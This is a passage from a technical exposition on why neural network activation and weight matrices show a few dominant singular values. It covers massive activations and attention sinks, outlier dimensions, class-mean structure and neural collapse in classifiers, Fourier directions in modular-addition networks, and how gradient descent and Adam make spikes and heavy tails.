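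The square of the largest singular value is the maximum of ‖Xv‖² over unit vectors v. If v points along the first token's vector, that token contributes M to ‖Xv‖² and the others together contribute αR, so the square of the largest singular value is at least M + αR.

The total squared norm is M + R, so the leading direction's share is at least (M + αR)/(M + R). In a text of 1,024 tokens, if the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, the leading direction holds at least about 91% of the squared norm, even if the first vector is perpendicular to all the others. This lower bound is 99.9% if the first vector is 1,000 times as long, but only 9% if it is ten times as long. Stacking many texts doesn't dilute the leading direction's share, because each text adds a first token with nearly the same vector.

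Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models with between 410 million and 8 billion parameters on about 7,500 school mathematics problems. At the layer where the first token's vector became huge, the entropy of the squared singular values dropped and most attention heads began to use that token as a sink. Across models, changes in the vector's length correlated at −0.9 with changes in entropy and at 0.58 with changes in the share of heads using the sink. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, σ₁² was almost equal to the first token's squared length, so the bound was nearly exact. In Pythia models, the pattern appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps.

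To test the cause, the researchers removed the feed-forward block's contribution to the first token at the layer where the huge vector arises. In LLaMA3 8B, the vector was then at most twice as long as the others, instead of at least a hundred times as long. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and no head used the first token as a sink, whereas at least 85% of heads had done so before. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages, and the compression disappeared only when every stage was removed. In some cases the sinks persisted after the compression had gone, so massive activations are less reliably linked to sinks than to the singular values.

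It is unclear how far the LLaMA3 intervention flattened the spectrum, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the plotted entropy as normalised but quote its values in bits. An entropy of 0.5 bits would leave at least 89% of the squared norm in one direction, perhaps because of a strong mean. If 0.5 is instead a fraction of the maximum possible entropy, many more directions share the squared norm.

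To check whether a token caused the gap, an analyst can drop its row and repeat the SVD. This differs from the intervention, which changes the attention patterns and so alters the other tokens' vectors in later layers. The row to drop is not always the first, so it helps to list the row lengths beforehand. An absolute cutoff on length would fail for Gemma 7B, where the first token's vector is long from the start and stands out because the other vectors shrink.

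The gap in the singular values also depends on the layer. It can be huge in a model's middle layers and modest near the output, because the other tokens' vectors grow in the last 15% or so of the layers. Over those layers, the first token's vector goes from more than a thousand times as large as the others to less than ten times as large.

Dropping the beginning marker loses little text content, but dropping every long row is riskier because some may belong to real words. Scaling each row to length one keeps all the tokens but discards any information in the row lengths.

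### Coordinates with huge values

A few coordinates of the residual stream also have much larger values than the rest across many tokens. In the noise example, multiplying one column by 13.2 gives a singular value of about 1,316, and its right singular vector points almost exactly along that coordinate. Outlier dimensions are often defined as those with at least five times the average variance. A column that just meets this threshold gives a singular value only about 1.7 times the noise edge. Many outlier dimensions therefore don't produce a tenfold gap.

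These large values line up with individual coordinates, which is surprising. Every part of a transformer reads from and writes to the residual stream through weight matrices, so rotating the stream and adjusting these matrices to compensate would leave the network's function unchanged. Strong features should therefore spread over many coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the reason in a 200-million-parameter model. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had at least one value above 6 in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens.

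They measured the alignment by kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher for a heavy-tailed one. The model's activation vectors had a kurtosis far above 3, but randomly rotating them brought it down to almost exactly 3. The heavy tails remained when layer normalisation was replaced with a version that does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Layer normalisation had been one possible cause because it rescales each vector and treats coordinates differently.

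Another possible cause was rounding error. Elhage and colleagues rotated a trained model, and its loss hardly changed. They then trained new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. With one rotation shared by all layers, the residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the heavy tails remained in the coordinates the layers computed in. With a different rotation for every read and write, the tails nearly vanished. Both models reached about the same loss as the original, so the network can learn without the alignment.

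This left Adam, a standard optimiser that scales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. Adam treats the coordinates separately, so it can favour directions that lie along them. Elhage and colleagues attributed the effect to Adam only provisionally, by elimination. A direct test would train the same model with an optimiser that has no preferred coordinates.

Adam might explain why a strong direction lies along a coordinate, but not why it is strong. Rotating the coordinates leaves every singular value the same. If we rotate the example matrix, no single coordinate stands out any more, but its largest singular value is still 1,316. Earlier researchers offered a compatible explanation for the high variance itself. They traced it to word frequency, because common tokens had much larger values in the outlier dimensions than rare ones.

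Models differ greatly in how much one direction dominates. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance at different depths.

| Model | Width | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 402 | 1 | 3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 |
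| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 1,129 | 794 | 611 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest activations in the middle layers were around 8,000, compared with a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama. Li and Subramani attribute the single-component collapse to such outlier dimensions. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean first, so an ordinary mean is unlikely to be the cause. But a massive activation is extreme in both its token and its coordinate, and the maximum over all entries doesn't show whether a whole column is large or only a few of its rows.

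The Llama result seems to contradict Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who found that a single direction dominated the middle layers of LLaMA3 8B. The most likely explanation is that Li and Subramani recorded only selected words, mostly nouns, verbs and adjectives, so their sample did not include the beginning marker's huge vector. The low maximum they measured in Llama fits this explanation. If it is correct, leaving out one row per text is enough to change the result from about one component to about two thousand.

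The usual remedy for extreme coordinates is to divide each column by its standard deviation. This gives coordinates that barely vary the same weight as those that vary a lot, so it can inflate noise. It also works only if the strong direction lies along a coordinate. In the rotated example, every column has nearly the same standard deviation, so the gap remains. Dropping the suspect column and repeating the SVD is a cleaner test, although the column may carry useful information.

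### Telling the three causes apart

In the example matrix, all three causes can produce the same singular values. They differ in the singular vectors and in what removes the gap.

| Cause | Size needed for a tenfold gap | Left singular vector (tokens) | Right singular vector (coordinates) | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.42 standard deviations in every coordinate | Nearly equal entries | Direction of the mean | Centring |
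| One token | 42 times the usual length | One large entry | Direction of that token | Dropping its row |
| One coordinate | 13 times the usual standard deviation | Many entries of both signs | One large entry | Rescaling or dropping its column |

It is better to check the row lengths first, drop any extreme rows, centre the remaining rows, and examine the columns last. If a massive activation occupies a single entry, rescaling its column removes the gap just as dropping its row does, so an analyst who starts with the columns may blame the wrong cause. An extreme token also shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation of its largest coordinates. Centring removes any coordinate value that is large but constant across tokens, because it is part of the mean.

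Several of these causes can together produce a leading group, for example a strong mean and a few extreme tokens. If the extreme tokens' vectors all share a direction, together they produce only one large singular value.

### Do networks use these components?

These tests only identify where a singular value comes from. A component that one of them removes is not necessarily an artefact, because the network may still depend on its average vector, its massive activations or its outlier dimensions.

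Cao and colleagues keep the mean when they train with 4-bit numbers, multiplying it by the weights separately and adding the result back to every token. A mean vector that passes through a weight matrix adds the same output to every token, as a learned bias would, and later layers may rely on that output. Deleting the mean from a running network would therefore change its computation, but centring a matrix for analysis does not affect the network.

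Massive activations may also have a function. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented them in LLaMA3 8B, the attention heads lost their usual way of having no effect. The researchers suggest that models use these activations to limit how much information tokens exchange in the middle layers. OpenAI's GPT OSS models still develop massive activations and some attention sinks at the beginning marker, even though each head has a learned option to attend to no token. The researchers suspect that the activations serve as a bias in these models. Both explanations are hypotheses. The interventions show that massive activations cause the sinks in several models, but they don't show that the models need these activations.

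Researchers have disagreed for years about how much outlier dimensions matter. Several groups found that removing them sharply reduced the performance of early language models. Others argued that they contribute little to a model's decisions, and that removing them makes its embeddings agree better with human judgements of similarity. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, tested how well a single dimension can classify inputs. They fine-tuned eight small models on five binary classification tasks, then kept only the dimension with the highest variance and classified each input by whether its value in that dimension was above or below a threshold.

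This single number was nearly enough for GPT-2. Its average score fell from 81.9 to 79.7, and its score for judging whether film reviews were positive fell by less than a tenth of a point. BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa lost between 16% and 19% of their performance on average. The dimension with the highest variance was not always the most useful. On a question-answering task, BERT lost about 23% of its performance with its highest-variance dimension but only 0.56% with its fifth highest.

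Rudman and colleagues conclude that outlier dimensions can hold knowledge about a task. The evidence is weaker than it sounds for pretrained models, because a two-way choice needs only one number, and fine-tuning can encode that number along any direction that is already easy to change. GPT-2's three largest outlier dimensions were the same before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning reused them. This shows that a network can use a dominant direction, but not what that direction did before fine-tuning.

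The tail can hold important information even when one component explains most of the variance. Li and Subramani trained linear classifiers to predict a word's grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, from its activation vector. Accuracy was 97.1% in the middle layer of GPT-2 Small, where one component explained at least 90% of the variance, and 97.4% in Llama, where reaching 90% took about two thousand components. The English data had eight grammatical forms, and a linear classifier could hardly separate them by their position along a single component. Most of the grammatical information in GPT-2 must therefore lie in the directions that share the remaining 10% or less of the variance.

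## When does the leading group match something known to be in the task?

For most networks, nobody knows beforehand what the leading singular values should correspond to, so there is little to check an interpretation against. Image classifiers and networks that learn modular arithmetic are exceptions. A classifier has to separate a known number of classes, and small networks trained on modular addition tend to learn one well-understood algorithm. In both cases, we can predict the leading directions and roughly how many there should be, then compare the prediction with the spectrum.

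### Class means in image classifiers

Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, studied classifiers trained on C classes with the same number of images in each. Take the activation matrix of one layer, with one row per image. Each row h is the sum of three parts:

h = μ + (μ_c − μ) + (h − μ_c)

Here μ is the global mean over all images and μ_c is the mean of the image's class. The global mean adds a term of rank one. The C differences μ_c − μ sum to zero, so they span at most C − 1 directions. The last part varies from image to image and can fill the whole space. If the first two parts are strong enough, the spectrum should have one singular value from the global mean, C − 1 from the class means, and a bulk.

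We can estimate how strong the class means must be by dividing the rows of the earlier noise matrix, which has 10,000 rows, 1,000 dimensions and an edge at about 132, into ten classes. Suppose the ten differences μ_c − μ all have length ρ and spread evenly over nine directions. Their total squared norm, 10,000ρ², is then split equally among nine singular values of about 33ρ each. These values leave the bulk once ρ exceeds 1.7, about 5% of the length of a typical noise vector. They reach ten times the edge when ρ is about 39, or 1.25 standard deviations per coordinate, compared with 0.42 for a global mean. In general, the means of C classes must be √(C − 1) times as long as a global mean to produce the same gap.

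Gradients have a further level of structure because they depend on the label as well as the image. For each image, Papyan also computed the gradient under each incorrect label. Averaging the gradients for each combination of true class and assumed label gives C² averages. The differences between averages with the same true class produce another group of about C² values. Backpropagated errors, which are the derivatives of the loss with respect to a layer's output, also have this structure.

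| Part of the spectrum | Number of values | With ten classes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest value | 1 | 1 | Global mean |
| Main group of outliers | C − 1 | 9 | Differences between class means |
| Secondary group, in gradients and errors | about C² | 80 or 90 | Differences between assumed labels |
| Bulk | all others | all others | Variation within classes |

The size of the secondary group depends on how it is counted. Papyan's general scheme gives C(C − 1), or 90 for ten classes. For the gradient experiments, though, Papyan treated the gradients for correct labels separately, because they average almost to zero at the end of training. That leaves C − 1 averages per class, and subtracting their mean removes one more direction for each class, which gives C(C − 2), or 80. Anyone testing such a count has to settle these details before looking at the spectrum.

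### Knocking out a suspected cause

Papyan tested these attributions with two kinds of knockout. Let A be the matrix under study and B the part of it that the suspected cause contributes. A subtraction knockout computes

A − B

and a projection knockout computes

(I − BB†)A(I − BB†)

where I is the identity matrix and B† is the pseudoinverse of B. The product BB† projects any vector onto the directions that B occupies, so I − BB† removes those directions. This version is for symmetric matrices, such as the activations' second-moment matrix, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the activation matrix divided by its number of rows. For a weight matrix, Papyan used

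(I − UUᵀ)A(I − VVᵀ)

where U and V hold the left and right singular vectors of B. If the outliers disappear and the bulk stays in place, Papyan attributes the outliers to B.

Subtraction works only if B has the right size as well as the right directions. B meets both conditions for activations, because their second-moment matrix is exactly the sum of a part from the class means and a part from variation within classes. Projection requires only the right directions, but it removes everything along them. Suppose images of the same class vary a lot in brightness, and brightness lies along a difference between two class means. Projection would remove this variation too, and it would be wrongly attributed to the class means.

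A projection knockout also tests the number of outliers. By Cauchy's interlacing theorem, removing k directions can eliminate at most k outliers. If a ten-class network had fifteen outliers, at least five would remain after removing its ten class means. But the result means little if B comes from the spectrum, because removing the top ten singular vectors always removes the top ten singular values. Papyan's B avoids this problem because it comes from the image labels.

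Shuffling the labels and recomputing the class means is a useful control. In the noise example with nine large class values, subtracting the shuffled class means would lower the corresponding eigenvalues by only about 0.1% on average. Projection is less suitable for this control because averages of random groups of images still tend to align with the strongest directions in the data, so projecting them out would weaken some of the real outliers.

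### What the knockouts did

Papyan applied the projection knockout to networks with eight layers and 2,048 neurons per hidden layer, trained on three standard image datasets with ten classes each. In the deeper layers, removing the class means moved the ten largest eigenvalues of the activations into the bulk and hardly changed the others. Because the knockout removes all ten class means together, it tests the ten eigenvalues as a group and doesn't separately show that the largest comes from the global mean.

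In the early layers, the class means were too weak to produce ten outliers. With depth, they grew relative to the variation within classes, and the outliers emerged from the bulk one layer after another. Apart from the largest, the outliers also became more similar in size. The backpropagated errors also had clear outliers near the output, which faded towards the input.

The secondary group was harder to see. In the gradients of VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters, it appeared only when Papyan plotted the spectrum of the matrix's logarithm, where it lay below the main bulk. Subtracting the differences between assumed labels made the group disappear, so it was real. But it was not part of the leading group in this network, and looking for a gap at the top of the spectrum would not have revealed it.

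For weights, the argument relies on weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero during training. When training has converged, the total gradient is zero, so the penalty's pull exactly balances the gradient of the loss. For a layer with weight matrix W and decay strength η, this means

W = −(1/η) × average of δhᵀ

where h is the activation vector entering the layer and δ is the backpropagated error at its output. The weight matrix is thus itself an average over training images. Replacing h and δ with their class means gives a matrix of rank at most C. When Papyan projected out this matrix, the ten largest singular values of the weights in the deeper layers fell back towards the others, which again stayed almost where they were. This is a direct explanation of a leading group in a weight matrix, but it applies only to networks that were trained with weight decay and have nearly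 converged.

Papyan also warns against relying on eigenvalues alone. When the class means are weak, they produce no outliers, but the class structure is still there and can be measured directly from the labels. The lack of a gap is therefore poor evidence that a layer has no information about the classes.

### Neural collapse

When a classifier is trained long after it fits all its training data, its last hidden layer often approaches a very regular arrangement called neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues also described in 2020. *MahaVar* (2026) lists four properties. The activations of each class converge to their class mean, and the centred class means become equally long and equally far apart. The weight vectors of the final classifier line up with these means, and the network chooses the class whose mean is nearest to the input's activation.

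Centred class means that are equally long and equally far apart form a regular simplex. Three classes give an equilateral triangle, which lies in a plane, and four give a tetrahedron, which needs three dimensions. In general, C classes need C − 1 dimensions, and the cosine between any two centred means is −1/(C − 1). With ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) notes that later theory showed this arrangement minimises the usual classification loss under mild conditions.

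Neural collapse therefore predicts that, after centring, there should be C − 1 equal singular values and the rest should be close to zero. Because the leading values are equal, it makes no sense to call one of their singular vectors the "cat direction".

One can check the equal sizes by computing the entropy effective rank of the class means, which is C − 1 for a perfect simplex. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) did this for supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to place images of the same class close together. The effective rank was 9.0 with 10 classes, matching the prediction of 9, but only 66.7 with 100 classes, where the prediction was 99. The class means may still have spanned all 99 dimensions in the second case, because unequal singular values alone can lower the effective rank. *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026), as its title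 indicates, also links the collapse to the choice of optimiser, so the number of classes doesn't determine the spectrum by itself.

Garrod and Keating (2026), in *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning*, derived many of Papyan's observations from neural collapse. They modelled the last few layers of a network and assumed that the earlier layers could produce any activations at all. For linear layers with a squared-error loss and weak enough weight decay, they proved that every weight matrix at the best solution has the form

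W = s(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ)

where v_c is the mean of class c as it enters the layer and u_c is its mean as it leaves, both scaled to length one. This is an ideal two-tier spectrum, with C singular values equal to s and all the others zero.

The count here is C instead of C − 1 because the class means are not centred. In this model they are perpendicular to one another, and the global mean contributes a singular value of the same size as the rest. Subtracting the global mean leaves a simplex with C − 1 equal singular values. In some of the layers Papyan measured, the global mean produced an outlier well above the others, which the model does not reproduce.

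Garrod and Keating tested the theory on classifiers trained on MNIST. For one layer's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to that layer's weights, the theory predicts C² = 100 outliers. All 100 appeared early in training. They then moved closer together but never became equal, which Garrod and Keating attribute to differences between real networks and their idealised model. The theory is weaker for layers with ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero. Neural collapse is not optimal there, so the proof covers only the best of the collapsed solutions. Similar outliers still appeared in their ReLU experiments.

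### Modular addition

Modular addition works like addition on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 is 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small one-layer transformer to add this way, using 30% of all pairs of numbers below 113. The model memorised these pairs early on but needed around 10,000 passes through the data to learn to add the other pairs correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

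Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the trained weights. The network converts each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, and represents it by its cosine and sine. The whole number k is the frequency. Later layers combine these values to get the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. The network then scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is largest when c is correct. A single frequency would leave close competitors. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Adding several frequencies therefore makes the correct answer stand out, and this network used five, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

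Each frequency needs two directions, because the cosine alone cannot distinguish a from 113 − a. If the embedding matrix has one column per number, it should be approximately a sum of terms

p_k c_kᵀ + q_k s_kᵀ

with one such pair for each frequency. Here c_k lists the 113 cosines, s_k lists the 113 sines, and p_k and q_k are directions in the network's embedding space. The cosine and sine lists for all frequencies are perpendicular to one another, so five frequencies give a matrix of rank ten. If p_k and q_k are also perpendicular and equally long, the numbers lie on a circle and the two singular values are equal.

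In that case, the singular vectors of the pair can be any rotation of the cosine and sine, which shifts the wave's starting point. If two frequencies have similar strengths, their singular vectors can also mix, so one vector may contain several frequencies. A discrete Fourier transform avoids this problem by writing each row of the matrix as a sum of a constant and 56 fixed cosine-sine pairs. The analyst then adds up the squared norm at each frequency. In a matrix without structure, any five frequencies would hold about 9% of the squared norm, since they cover ten of the 113 directions.

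The embedding of Nanda and colleagues' network had substantial norm at six frequencies, but the later layers made significant use of only five. Each frequency takes two directions, so the embedding is expected to have twelve leading singular values, although the algorithm uses only ten directions. A leading group can thus contain components that the rest of the network hardly uses.

The ten directions are clearest in the matrix that maps the network's 512 hidden neurons to its output scores. When the researchers fitted this matrix with the cosines and sines of the five frequencies, the remainder had less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm, so the ten directions hold more than 99.99% of the squared norm. The eleventh singular value is therefore at most 0.55% of the norm, and the root-mean-square of the first ten is at least 57 times the eleventh.

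Ablations confirmed that the network depends on these directions. When the researchers kept only the ten directions of neuron activity that this matrix reads, the test loss halved, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. When they removed only these ten, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

The task does not determine the number of frequencies. Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights each used three or four frequencies, mostly different ones, so their maps to the output should have six or eight leading directions. We can predict in advance that the directions come in cosine-sine pairs, but we have to get the number of pairs from the Fourier transform before comparing it with the SVD.

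### Later tests of the Fourier structure

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) decomposed the weights of a recurrent network trained on addition modulo 113. The embedding, input and output matrices each needed twelve singular components for perfect accuracy, which is the number that six frequencies would require. Keeping only the other components reduced accuracy to 0.885%, which is chance. In the embedding, the twelve leading values made up 85.4% of the sum of all singular values, so they were on average about 49 times as large as the other 101.

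But the matrix that updates the internal state needed 32 components, which a simple count of frequencies does not explain. These counts are also based on accuracy rather than a gap in the spectrum, so they show how many components the network needs, which may differ from how many stand out in the spectrum.

The pairing is also visible in individual components. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper, applied principal component analysis to embeddings for addition modulo 91. The first two components had frequency 35, the next two had frequency 8, and the fifth and sixth had frequency 25. Plotting the first component against the second placed the numbers on a circle, but plotting components with different frequencies against each other did not. Since 35/91 equals 5/13, the frequency-35 wave repeats every 13 numbers, so the 91 numbers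 gather at 13 points on the circle.

The structure doesn't depend on grokking. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compared networks that generalised late with networks that improved steadily, and found that both learned Fourier components. Individual neurons were about equally concentrated on single frequencies, with mean scores of 0.43 for grokking and 0.53 for steady learning.

The training method affects how many neurons carry out the computation. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 and found the same Fourier algorithm with every method that produced grokking. With the standard Adam optimiser, about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer were effectively in use, according to the participation ratio of their outgoing weights. Rescaling the gradients to give every neuron a learning signal of the same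 size raised this number to 254. The number of active neurons is therefore not a reliable way to identify the algorithm, and it is a different quantity from the number of leading singular directions.

The Fourier check also depends on choosing the right basis. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that the number of dominant frequencies tracked learning well for modular addition, but modular multiplication needed a different measure. One likely reason is the order of the numbers. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition of exponents when each non-zero number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Putting an embedding's columns in this order doesn't change its singular values, but it can concentrate a spread-out Fourier transform on a few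 frequencies. A leading group that fails the usual Fourier check may therefore pass it after reordering.

### Why language models are harder

A matching count is useful evidence, but matching directions are much more convincing. Ten outliers in a ten-class network could be a coincidence. Chance is a very unlikely explanation when ten Fourier directions hold more than 99.99% of a matrix's squared norm and their expected share is 9%. A successful knockout then connects the outliers to a specific cause. But a knockout changes only a copy of the matrix, so an ablation is needed to show that the network uses the outliers.

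For a language model, the obvious classes are the possible next tokens. GPT-2 Small has 50,257 of them, and a regular simplex with that many corners would need 50,256 dimensions, but the model's residual stream has only 768. Papyan points out that when there are more classes than dimensions, the class means can fill the whole space, so they no longer produce a few outliers above a bulk.

Tokens also differ greatly in frequency, whereas Papyan's analysis and Garrod and Keating's model both assume equally large classes. Suppose the class means are perpendicular and all have length ρ. A class with n examples then contributes a singular value of ρ√n, so a token 100 times as common as another gets a singular value ten times as large. A tenfold gap could therefore be due only to differences in token frequency in the sample. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i,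 as it roughly is in many texts, the singular values fall as 1/√i, with no gap. This may be one source of the power laws that Liu, Paquette and Sous found in transformer activations, although real token means cannot all be perpendicular.

Variation within classes is also unlikely to vanish. The same token can follow very different texts, and the model needs to track those differences to predict later tokens. Most texts also allow several plausible next tokens, so they don't belong to a single class the way a photograph of a cat does.

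The same tests can still work for a small set of categories chosen in advance, such as the eight grammatical forms in Li and Subramani's English data. If each form has the same number of words, differences between the forms' means could produce at most seven outliers after centring, and a knockout could test whether they do. Starting from the categories is better than starting from the gap, because most of the grammatical information in the middle layer of GPT-2 Small lay outside the dominant component.

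## Why does training make a few singular values grow ahead of the rest?

Class means and Fourier directions explain which directions a network has to represent. The way gradient descent changes the weights makes some of the matching singular values large long before others, and it can make the gap in a network much wider than any gap in its task. The training equations have an exact solution for the simplest network that shows both effects.

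### Growth in a linear network

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) used gradient descent on the squared error to train a network with two layers of weights and no activation function, so its output is W₂W₁x. If the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, learning depends only on the matrix of correlations between inputs and desired outputs. Each term suvᵀ in the SVD of this matrix is a mode, which links an input pattern v to an output pattern u with strength s.

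Suppose each mode passes through its own direction in the hidden layer. Let p be the first layer's weight from v to that direction and q the second layer's weight from there to u, so the network's own strength for the mode is a = pq. Gradient descent then gives

τ dp/dt = q(s − a) and τ dq/dt = p(s − a)

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. By the product rule, a grows at the rate (p² + q²)(s − a)/τ. If p and q start equal, they stay equal, so p² and q² both equal a, and

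da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

With starting value a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ))

The right side of the growth equation includes the factor a because each layer's gradient passes through the other layer. A mode that both layers barely transmit therefore gets only a small gradient. While a is small, a grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s, so the gap between stronger and weaker modes keeps widening.

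If two modes have strengths 10 and 1, both start at 0.01, and τ = 1, the strong mode is half-learned at time 0.35 and the weak one at time 2.30.

| Time | Strong mode | Weak mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.29 | 0.016 | 79 |
| 0.5 | 9.57 | 0.027 | 358 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.07 | 144 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 0.36 | 28 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 10 |

At time 1 the ratio between the modes is 14 times the ratio in the task, and it falls to the task's ratio only if training continues. In a single layer of weights starting from zero, the modes would instead follow da/dt = (s − a)/τ, and their ratio would equal the task's ratio of 10 throughout training.

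These numbers describe the product W₂W₁. Each layer's singular values are the square roots of the product's, so at time 1 those of W₁ are 3.2 and 0.26. Their ratio is 12 at that point and eventually falls to 3.2. It is at least 10 only between times 0.27 and 1.2, so whether an analyst finds a tenfold gap in W₁ depends partly on when training stopped.

Smaller starting weights can also widen the gap between singular values. Suppose the task's strengths fall smoothly as 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on. If every singular value starts at 0.01, the first five reach 10, 4.9, 2.3, 0.93 and 0.43 at time 1. These fall faster than the task's strengths but have no clear gap. If they start at one millionth instead, the first reaches 9.97 at time 1.1 while the second reaches only 0.06, so a twofold difference in the task has become a roughly 170-fold difference in the singular values.

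Saxe and colleagues tested the solution on 32 input patterns, with outputs generated from a branching tree. Linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves fairly well, even though their modes didn't start out separated. Tanh networks did too, but the researchers caution that this match probably depends on the problem.

### The first gradient step

Most networks start with random weights that already have a bulk of sizeable singular values, and training adds to these weights. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) works out what a single gradient step adds to the first layer of a two-layer network.

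For each neuron, the gradient is an average over training examples of the input vector multiplied by the network's error, the neuron's output weight and the slope of its activation function. When the network's initial outputs are close to zero, the error is nearly equal to the label. The slopes vary, but replacing them with their average changes the gradient matrix very little when there are many examples. Every neuron's input weights then move along nearly the same vector, the sum of the inputs weighted by their labels, and neurons differ only in how far and in which direction they move along it. The update is therefore close to a rank-one matrix.

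If the network has as many neurons as input dimensions, the update acts like a signal of strength θ added to a square noise matrix whose largest singular value is about 2. The strength θ is proportional to the learning rate. Once θ passes the spike threshold, one singular value rises above the bulk, and the rest of the spectrum stays the same.

But the direction of the spike is less accurate than its size suggests. For a linear target without label noise, the formula of Ba and colleagues for the squared overlap between the spike's singular vector and the true direction simplifies to

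(n / (n + d)) × (1 − 1/θ²)

with n training examples and d input dimensions. A higher learning rate makes the second factor approach 1 but leaves the first unchanged. With four examples per dimension, the squared overlap can't exceed 0.8, an angle of about 27 degrees, and with one example per dimension the limit is 0.5, or 45 degrees. The spike can be ten times the edge of the bulk and still point well away from the target, because the update contains sampling error from the training data as well as signal.

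A spike also doesn't prove that the network has learned anything beyond a linear rule. Ba and colleagues proved that, with a learning rate that stays fixed as the network grows, the new features improve predictions but can't beat the best linear model of the raw inputs. The features beat that model only when the learning rate grew with the square root of the number of neurons, and then only for some targets.

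Training usually takes many steps on small random batches. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) extends the analysis to this case and finds that the contributions from the target add up over these steps, producing singular values that stand above a Marchenko-Pastur bulk as spikes.

### Why Adam produces a spike so easily

*From Spikes to Heavy Tails* (Kothapalli, Pang et al., 2024) compared plain gradient descent with Adam on a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden neurons. The target depended on a single input direction, and every step used all the training data, so there was no noise from random batches. Gradient descent needed a learning rate of about 2,000 to produce a spike in one step, whereas 0.1 was enough for Adam.

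Adam can create a large singular value in its first step because it moves every weight by nearly the same amount, using only the sign of each weight's gradient. If the gradient is rank-one, so is the matrix of its signs. A 1,500 by 1,000 rank-one matrix of plus and minus ones has a singular value of about 1,225, while the singular values of the random starting weights in this experiment only reach about 70. According to the spike formulas, the update adds a singular value that separates from the rest once the learning rate exceeds about 0.03, and the gap is tenfold at about 0.6. This rough calculation fits the experiment, in which a rate of 0.1 produced a spike and 0.01 did not.

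Taking signs also rotates the spike away from the gradient's direction, by about 37 degrees if the entries of that direction look Gaussian. Part of the leading direction then comes from the optimiser treating each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this treatment also causes the heavy tails in individual coordinates of the residual stream.

### From a spike to a heavy tail

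A gap created this way may not last. When Kothapalli and colleagues continued training with Adam at a learning rate of 0.2, the spike was there after one step, the bulk had begun to lose its shape by step 5, and a heavy tail was emerging by step 50. The heavy tail appeared within 10 steps at a learning rate of 1, but took 10,000 steps at 0.1 and about a million at 0.01. They also found heavy tails after 10 steps in two image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* had proposed a similar sequence, from random bulk to spikes to heavy tail, for much larger networks.

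The two-tier shape is thus one stage of training in these experiments. A spectrum without a gap may come from a network that has learned almost nothing or from one that has trained past the spike stage.

Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, measured how long this transition takes in 330 runs of a similar network. The number of steps was roughly proportional to

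Δ^(−0.63) × d^0.77

where Δ is the distance between the first spike and the bulk, measured in squared singular values, and d is the input dimension. Doubling the distance cut the time by about a third, and doubling the dimension raised it by about 70%. The fit explains 68% of the variation among runs that developed a heavy tail, so it is a trend and not an exact law.

Liu also proved that Adam's update rule can't spread the spike by itself, because if every gradient were a multiple of the same rank-one matrix, the updates would be rank-one too. For the spike to spread, later gradients have to move into other directions. Liu measured this change in the gradients before the tails appeared, but didn't derive it from the training equations.

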